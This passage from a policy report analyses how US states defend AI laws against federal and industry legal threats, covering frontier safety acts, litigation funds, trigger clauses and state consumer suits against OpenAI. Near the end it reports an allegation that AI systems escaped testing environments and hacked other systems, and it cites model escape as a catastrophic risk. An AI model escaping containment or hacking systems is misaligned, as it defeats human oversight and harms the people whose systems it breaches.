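Nobody appears to have surveyed state legislators about legal threats, so the evidence comes from what individual politicians told reporters. Those who kept pursuing AI laws tended to dismiss the threat. Georgia legislators said they were not backing down because of possible court battles, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump wants states to back down on AI laws* (2025). Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored SB 315, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative in South Carolina, agreed that states should not overregulate but denied that Washington could take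 away "my right to protect my constituents", as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

Legislators who retreated, as in Louisiana and Missouri, talked about broadband money or the White House. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026) suggested that legislators aligned with the administration might take threats of lawsuits and lost funding more seriously. That is plausible, but both threats came in the same executive order, and legislators had no need to distinguish them.

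These statements are biased, because defiance carries little risk for a politician and can win votes. Sponsors are also the people most committed to a bill, and the news rarely covers colleagues who quietly decided not to vote for it. The statements are good evidence that sponsors did not regard lawsuits as decisive, but they reveal little about everyone else's views.

### Did the threats filter out unlawful bills?

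A reasonable defence of threats to sue is that a legislature that drops an unconstitutional bill saves taxpayers the cost of a losing case and spares companies the cost of obeying an invalid law until a court strikes it down. If threats work this way, the bills that are dropped should be the legally weakest ones.

The 2026 record mostly fails that test. Utah's HB 286 required developers to publish safety plans, the kind of rule that has so far survived best in court. It covered only developers that train models with at least 10^26 computing operations and capped penalties at $1 million (The Next Web, 2026). The White House memo opposing the bill gave no legal reason. The closest thing to a legal objection came from Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, who was uneasy about a state legislating on national security, according to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026). But HB 286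 regulated companies, and no federal statute had displaced such rules.

Tennessee legislators removed the frontier rules and kept the chatbot rules, the opposite of what fear of lawsuits would lead us to expect. Chatbot rules are more open to a free speech challenge because they can govern what a product says to its users. Louisiana's bill on insurers was unusually safe from legal challenge, since federal law leaves insurance largely to the states. Florida's stalled package, which included rules on children's chatbots, is the best example of a legally exposed bill that died, but the speaker who blocked it gave a political reason.

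States enacted AI laws that were later challenged in court: California's and Minnesota's bans on certain AI outputs, California's disclosure rule for training data, and Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination. Thirty-one states now regulate political deepfakes, and federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's statutes. If fear of lawsuits effectively deterred legislation, it should have stopped these laws first.

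The near-disappearance of broad algorithmic discrimination bills is the strongest evidence on the other side. Those bills had legal problems, including vagueness and the equal protection claims against Colorado. But governors and businesses had objected to their cost long before the Justice Department went to court, and Virginia's governor vetoed one in 2025 for that reason. Litigation threats might also persuade legislators never to introduce the weakest bills, which would not show up in any count of bills.

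The sample is again small, and a bill's legal strength is a matter of judgement until a court rules. Threats can only separate legally weak bills from strong ones if the people making them care about legal merit. The White House objected to frontier and liability rules because of its AI policy, and it exempted child safety rules, which often raise free speech problems. NetChoice's letters come closer to doing this because they cite court rulings, but Connecticut signed SB 5 anyway.

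### Did the threats reduce the patchwork?

The other defence is that deterrence spares companies from having to follow inconsistent state rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned in December that varying definitions and enforcement standards raise costs and make it harder to develop new products. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, argued in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that the central problem is inconsistency across states, not any single rule.

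The Institute for Family Studies replied in *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) that 81% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 placed no mandates on private AI companies. The figure matches MultiState's breakdown but is a little too reassuring because it leaves out deepfake laws, some of which restrict the tools companies can offer.

The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety. The California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly identical definitions and enforcement, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described their common template as effectively a national standard. California and Illinois also bar their cities from adding frontier rules. The laws are similar because states copied one another, and the White House stopped a Utah bill that would have extended the similarity. Lobbyists are moving from trying to prevent state rules to asking for consistent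 ones, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*.

The rules differ much more for chatbots. Republican-backed bills tend to demand stronger age verification and parental supervision than Democratic ones, so a small company offering a companion chatbot nationally has a real compliance problem. The federal campaign did little to reduce that problem because it largely left chatbot laws alone.

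## What legislatures have done to withstand the threat

Careful drafting is probably one reason nobody appears to have sued over the frontier safety laws. Elsewhere, legislatures have raised money for lawyers, held a law back until other states passed the same one, repealed a rule that looked likely to lose in court, or left enforcement to private citizens. Most of these measures weaken the law, delay it or create problems for others.

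### Drafting a law that is harder to strike down

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly regulates what frontier developers publish, not how they build their models. It requires a large developer to write a safety framework, post it online and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer fails to publish, misleads the public, doesn't report a serious incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Courts have so far treated disclosure duties like these more favorably than limits on what AI systems produce.

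A developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it complies with SB 53, however risky its models are. The legislature seems to have known this. It found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", yet the act does not require due care.

California and New York both dropped stronger rules from their AI safety proposals. Earlier California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York removed audits and whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Some safety advocates thought the changes weakened the act considerably, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Illinois then passed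 a law requiring audits, which DLA Piper (2026) called its most notable addition. If nobody challenges the Illinois audit requirement, California and New York may have given up more than they needed to.

Narrow definitions help against a claim that a law is vague. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they can miss a capable model that was trained more efficiently. California's Department of Technology must review the thresholds every year, but it can only recommend changes.

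When New York rewrote the RAISE Act, it limited the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The limit is meant to counter the argument that a state is regulating business elsewhere, which helped to stop Minnesota's generic drug law. It barely narrows the law's reach, because the leading developers all offer their models in New York.

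The California and New York acts also contain findings, which are facts the legislature formally declares. New York's findings follow California's almost word for word. One finding is that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers provide enough consistent information to protect the public. A judge would consider how heavy the burden is and whether the state has a real reason to impose it, and this finding is relevant to both.

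Legislative findings are easy to write, but they carry little weight under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had relied on psychological studies, but the majority concluded the studies did not show that the games cause children to act aggressively.

All three frontier laws have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. In its 2012 Medicaid ruling, the Supreme Court cited such a clause as a reason to remove only the threat to states' funds and keep the Medicaid expansion. But a severability clause can't guarantee that what remains will be useful. If a court struck down SB 53's duty to publish a framework, the penalty for breaking a published framework would have little to apply to.

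### Deferring to an equivalent federal standard

California, New York and Illinois let companies follow federal rules in place of some state ones once a state agency has designated the federal rules as equivalent. The law firm Wilson Sonsini found Illinois's version the broadest of the three. Illinois's *Public Act 0538* treats a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with the whole act, but the standard must match the state's requirements on audits, catastrophic risk and incident reports. No federal rule appears to meet those conditions today.

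| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that equivalent federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state gets copies | The whole act |
| Designating a federal rule | Optional | Optional | Mandatory, if one meets the conditions |
| Who enforces the publishing duties | Attorney general | Attorney general, with no private suits | Attorney general, with no private suits |
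| City rules on frontier safety | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

These clauses benefit the state, because a developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it has violated state law. They may also have made a lawsuit less likely. OpenAI praised SB 53 for creating "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, still asked for a veto.

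Deference does not satisfy a federal government that objects to state rules as such. Skadden warned that the Justice Department could challenge the RAISE Act even in its amended form.

SB 53 has two more clauses of this kind. One provides that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true anyway. The other exempts a developer where the act "strictly conflicts" with the terms of its contract with a federal agency. This exemption probably protects the state from a claim that it is interfering with federal business, but it could also be used to avoid the law, because an agency that disliked SB 53 could write a contract term forbidding the developer to report incidents to California.

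### Paying for the defence

Vermont planned for a lawsuit when it passed Act 120, which required labels on genetically engineered food. Governor Peter Shumlin signed the act on 8 May 2014, and the Grocery Manufacturers Association and three other trade groups sued about five weeks later. Their *Amended Complaint* (2015) argued that federal regulators had confirmed the safety of more than 100 engineered crops since 1994 and had repeatedly declined to require labels.

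Vermont's legislature had already created a fund to defend its GMO labeling law and opened it to donations, which the state had never done before, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Vermont's Food Fight Fund Defends GMO Labeling Law*. Attorney General William Sorrell expected legal costs of about $1 million if the state won and up to $8 million if it lost, the Associated Press (2014) reported. An assistant attorney general had earlier put the cost of losing at up to $5 million. The challengers' legal fees presumably made up most of the difference between winning and losing.

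By the time the trade groups sued, the fund had collected about $17,000 from more than 400 donors. Connecticut Public (2014) reported that the fund could also receive up to $1.5 million from settlements in other cases, once the attorney general's office had received about $2.7 million in settlements to cover its own budget. That $1.5 million would have covered the cost of winning the suit, but less than a third of even the lower estimate of the cost of losing it.

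Opponents disliked where the donations came from. Nearly three-quarters of the early donors lived outside Vermont, and Parker, in *VT relying on out-of-state donations to fight its own GMO legal battles*, described the fund as a way for national campaigners to use the state's legal system for their cause. In *Vermont senator*, an article on the partisan Say Anything blog, state senator Kevin Mullin disputed a colleague's assurance that this was not a defence fund, pointing out that its $1.5 million limit matched an estimate of what a defence would cost. A fund shows that legislators expect a suit, and opponents can present that as a sign that the law is unsound.

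In April 2015 a federal judge refused to block Vermont's labels for genetically engineered food. She reviewed them under the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures, but thought the act's ban on calling such food "natural" probably violated the First Amendment. GMWatch's *Court declares Vermont's GM food labelling law constitutional* overstated the result, because the ruling was only preliminary. The labels became compulsory on 1 July 2016. Four weeks later a new federal law overrode them with a weaker national standard, which lets companies use a scannable code instead of words, and the appeals court never ruled on the case.

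The timetable helped Vermont as much as the money did. The act had a lead time of almost 26 months, so the judge could rule more than a year before the act applied to anyone, and the state lost nothing while it waited. New York and Illinois also gave developers time to prepare, but a company can wait to sue until the last week before a law takes effect, as xAI did in Minnesota.

California has funded litigation directly. In February 2025 Governor Newsom signed a $25 million appropriation for the state's Department of Justice to fight the new Trump administration in court, and a companion bill gave another $25 million to legal aid groups. The first sum, only about 65 cents per resident, allowed the state to file dozens of suits. Because the money was for disputes with the federal government, it would help with a suit by the AI Litigation Task Force but not with one by NetChoice. Legislators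 must also renew the funding every few years.

Governments that can't afford to defend their laws have turned to philanthropists. Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation set up a $4 million fund in March 2015 to help poorer countries defend tobacco laws against trade and investment claims. Uruguay won its case against Philip Morris the following year. Its defence cost about $10 million, and the tribunal ordered the company to pay $7 million of that. Because a single case can cost more than the whole fund, the fund probably helps most by paying for early legal advice and making threats less frightening.

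Donated legal help is the other way to cut the bill. In Vermont, the consumer group VPIRG and the Center for Food Safety asked to join the case on the state's side, with help from a law school clinic. The Brady Center gave similar help to Pennsylvania cities with gun ordinances, and a part-time attorney defended East Brunswick's vending machine ban at a discount. Donated help is only available for laws that interest a group with lawyers, and the group's aims may differ from the government's. For example, a national organisation may want a landmark ruling when the town would rather settle. Donated help also doesn't usually cover a fee award if the town loses.

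### Spreading the risk across states

Connecticut passed a labelling law in 2013, before Vermont did, but included a trigger clause, which delays a law's effect until a stated condition is met. Four other states had to pass similar laws first, including at least one that bordered Connecticut. The northeastern states with such laws also needed a combined population of more than 20 million. Maine's law, signed in January 2014, would take effect only when five contiguous states, including Maine, had passed such laws.

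Neither law's condition for taking effect came close to being met. Vermont and Maine together have about two million people, a tenth of the population Connecticut's law required. Maine borders only New Hampshire, which never passed a labelling law, and that alone kept Maine's law from taking effect. The 2016 federal law then overrode both Connecticut's and Maine's laws.

A trigger clause is very effective at avoiding lawsuits, because a company has trouble showing that it will be harmed by a law that may never take effect. It also writes into statute the habit of waiting for another government to go first. If every state had used one, no labelling law would have taken effect anywhere. Vermont's legislature decided against a trigger, and although the state's market is small, its law led several of the largest food companies to add labels nationwide. The prospect of more state laws also pushed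 Congress to act, though not in the way Vermont wanted.

States regulating frontier AI have copied one another. Governor Newsom described California's SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Springfield Business Journal reported that the Illinois law was modelled on those of California and New York, and that Governor Pritzker, when he signed it, blamed Congress for failing to pass similar legislation.

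When states pass near-identical laws, a company gains less by suing over one of them. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so a company that defeated one state's law would still have to obey the other two. Each state can also reuse the others' legal research, and it is harder for companies to complain of inconsistent rules. But the laws share weaknesses too. If the Supreme Court found that compelling a company to publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment, all three laws would lose that requirement. A state that wants to match the others may also have to weaken its own bill, as New York did.

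Attorneys general can share the cost by acting together, since dozens of states can sign one complaint or brief that a few offices write. They have tried to prevent the one threat that good drafting can't defeat, a federal preemption statute. In a September letter to Congress, 26 of them also asked for the power to enforce any federal AI rules themselves, according to the Minnesota Attorney General. But a coalition can only ask for what all its members accept, and this one needed support from both parties.

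### Ending a case before it sets a precedent

A government that expects to lose can repeal or amend the challenged rule, which often moots the case. New York City did this with a rule that barred people licensed to keep a handgun at home from taking it to a shooting range or second home outside the city. Gun owners sued in 2013 and lost in two courts. In January 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal, its first major gun rights case in almost a decade. That July the city loosened the rule, and New York State changed its law to the same effect. In April 2020 the Court ruled 6–3 that the main claim was moot.

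Justice Alito wrote in dissent that the majority had let the city manipulate the Court's docket. The city's retreat protected gun regulators for only a little over two years. In June 2022 the Court struck down New York State's limits on carrying concealed handguns, in a decision that made gun laws across the country harder to defend.

Under *Lackey v. Stinnie*, a state that repeals in time usually avoids paying the challenger's lawyers too, as Colorado probably will.

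Repeal makes most sense when a lawsuit over a minor law puts an important one at risk. California faces a version of that choice now. A broad ruling for xAI in the appeal over AB 2013, the training data law, could weaken SB 53, which matters much more for safety. Repealing AB 2013 might remove the danger, but an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until 2028, and one that takes effect sooner needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The state would also abandon a law that has survived so far. If governments repeal whenever a case reaches a higher court, the courts don't settle what the Constitution allows, and other legislatures keep facing the same threats.

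### Choosing who enforces a law and who defends it

Texas made its 2021 abortion law, SB 8, hard to challenge in advance by barring state officials, whom challengers would normally sue, from enforcing it. The law banned abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, which was unconstitutional under the Supreme Court precedents of the time. Almost any private person could enforce it by suing anyone who performed or assisted a banned abortion, and could collect at least $10,000 plus legal costs.

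That left abortion providers with hardly any official to sue. In December 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court let them proceed only against medical licensing officials. Three months later the Texas Supreme Court ruled that those officials could not enforce the act either, which ended that challenge. Abortions in Texas had fallen by roughly half in the ban's first month. Providers could still have argued in any individual case that the ban was unconstitutional, but few would risk unlimited claims to do so.

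The main objection to enforcement by private lawsuits is that it works against any constitutional right. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the purpose and effect of SB 8, Texas's abortion law, was "to nullify this Court's rulings". The Firearms Policy Coalition, a gun rights group, supported the abortion providers in court because it expected states to copy the law against gun owners. California did so in 2022, with an act that let private citizens sue people who make or sell certain banned weapons. The act also required anyone who challenged a state gun law and lost any part of the case to pay the government's legal fees. A federal judge struck down that fee rule within months.

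Private enforcement also has practical drawbacks. The state can't drop a weak or abusive case, and state courts may refuse to hear plaintiffs who haven't been harmed. A Texas judge dismissed one SB 8 suit for that reason in 2022.

Private enforcement modelled on SB 8, the Texas abortion law, would work poorly for frontier AI. SB 8 worked because clinics stopped providing abortions and so never gave a court the chance to rule. A large AI company could afford to break the rule once, be sued, and take its constitutional defence to the Supreme Court. Unlike SB 8, frontier AI laws leave enforcement of their main duties to the attorney general, which spares developers many private suits but gives challengers a single official to sue. In Colorado, the attorney general's agreement alone was enough to freeze the AI Act for everyone.

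A moderate alternative is to let people injured by a violation sue, alongside the state, as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots does. An injunction against the attorney general would not normally bind these private plaintiffs, so a company gains less from a pre-enforcement suit. The law also does not need to offer bounties to people who were not injured.

Legislatures can also secure the power to defend their own laws when the attorney general won't. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that Virginia's House of Delegates could not appeal alone over a redistricting plan, because state law made the attorney general responsible for representing Virginia. In *Berger v. North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2022), the Court let North Carolina's legislative leaders join a case over the state's voter ID law because a state statute expressly authorised them to. A legislature that wants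 this power should therefore write it into law before anyone sues.

If Colorado's leaders had held such a power, they could have opposed the freeze that Weiser accepted. But when a legislature uses this power, taxpayers may pay for two sets of lawyers who contradict each other, and a judge may trust the defence less when the state's attorney general disagrees with it. The power also passes to whichever party controls the legislature next.

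### Acting without a new statute

A government can set conditions on the AI it buys. Courts treat a state spending its own money more like a private customer than a regulator, so the dormant Commerce Clause generally doesn't restrict it. San José, California, founded a coalition of public agencies in 2023 that shares a standard vendor agreement and a form on which suppliers describe how their AI systems work and how they tested them. A town without an AI expert can use both. The December 2025 executive order told White House advisers not to propose overriding state rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI, so this is one of the few areas the administration has promised to leave alone in its campaign against state AI laws.

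The protection ends when a government uses its purchasing to punish companies. Wisconsin refused to do business with companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the policy because the state was regulating employers, not choosing good supplies. By the same logic, a city that requires a chatbot vendor to test the product it is selling is in a stronger legal position than one that refuses to buy from any company without a safety framework. Purchasing rules also cover only what the government buys, and a small city's contract is unlikely to change how anyone trains a frontier model.

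State attorneys general have made more use of old laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it rushed safety testing and allowed harm to children. Arizona's suit also alleges that OpenAI designed the product to make users dependent, offered unlicensed medical and legal advice, and hid incidents in which its AI systems escaped testing environments and hacked other systems.

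The states seek penalties, the deletion of data, and orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specified safeguards. SB 53 provides no remedy as strong as such an order. The attorneys general are suing separately because they hope to put their cases before local juries. Arkansas added claims such as negligence and defective design, and Montana relied partly on its privacy law.

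Enforcement of existing law by state attorneys general avoids most of the threats that legislators face. There is no bill for a lobbyist to stop and no new statute for a company to challenge in advance, and federal courts generally won't interrupt a state's enforcement case once it is under way in state court. In Nebraska, a frontier safety bill stalled in the spring after the White House pressed legislators, but the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in October. Seven of the eight attorneys general who have taken this route are Republicans. The federal government would have difficulty objecting, since the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic long demands for safety documents on the same day.

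No court has ruled on the claims yet, and OpenAI can still raise the First Amendment or Section 230 in its defence. Even if the states win, consumer law is a poor replacement for safety rules because it usually applies after something has gone wrong. A deception claim also depends on what a company told the public, so companies can most easily avoid future suits by saying less about safety, unless a law like SB 53 requires them to publish safety information. Eight juries could produce eight different sets of obligations, which would create the patchwork that companies complain about, and no legislature would have voted for it.

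### Which measures suit a small city and which a large state

| Measure | Small city | Large state |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow drafting, findings and severability | Yes | Yes |
| Deferring to a federal standard | Rarely relevant | Yes |
| Its own litigation fund | Too expensive | Yes |
| Donated counsel | Yes, arranged before the vote | Useful but not essential |
| Copying another government's rule | Yes | Yes |
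| Trigger clause | Only as a last resort | No |
| Repeal before judgment | Yes | Only to protect a more important law |
| Private enforcement like SB 8 | Usually lacks the power | Not worth the risk |
| Purchasing conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer protection suits | Usually lacks the power | Yes |

A small city gains most from measures that cut its legal bill. The hypothetical town discussed earlier expected to lose $4,300 by adopting an ordinance worth $200,000. If it split the $80,000 cost of defence with nine other towns that passed the same ordinance, it would instead gain about $60,000. Better drafting helps somewhat less. If it halved the town's 30% chance of losing in court, the town would gain about $35,000, and it could give up just over a quarter of the ordinance's value to get that improvement and still break even.

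The city also has to check that it has the power to act, because state preemption defeated more local rules in the tobacco and gun cases than the Constitution did. An opinion from the state attorney general helps, though the one that reassured Ames turned out to be wrong. Cities in California and Illinois cannot pass frontier safety rules, but they can attach conditions to their own purchases. Their lawyers may not be able to use consumer law. California lets only its largest cities, including San Francisco, bring unfair competition suits on their own authority. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that make fake nude images in 2024, two years before Minnesota's ban on such software took effect.

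A large state can afford to defend a law, so its main concern is a defeat that damages other laws. This favours narrow statutes that match other states' laws, enough lead time for a court to rule before the law takes effect, and repeal only when a less important law threatens a more important one. Companies rarely abandon a market the size of California or New York, so these states' main advantage is that they can change a product nationwide by going first, and smaller states can then copy a law that has already survived in court. A trigger clause would waste that advantage by making the law wait for other states to act.
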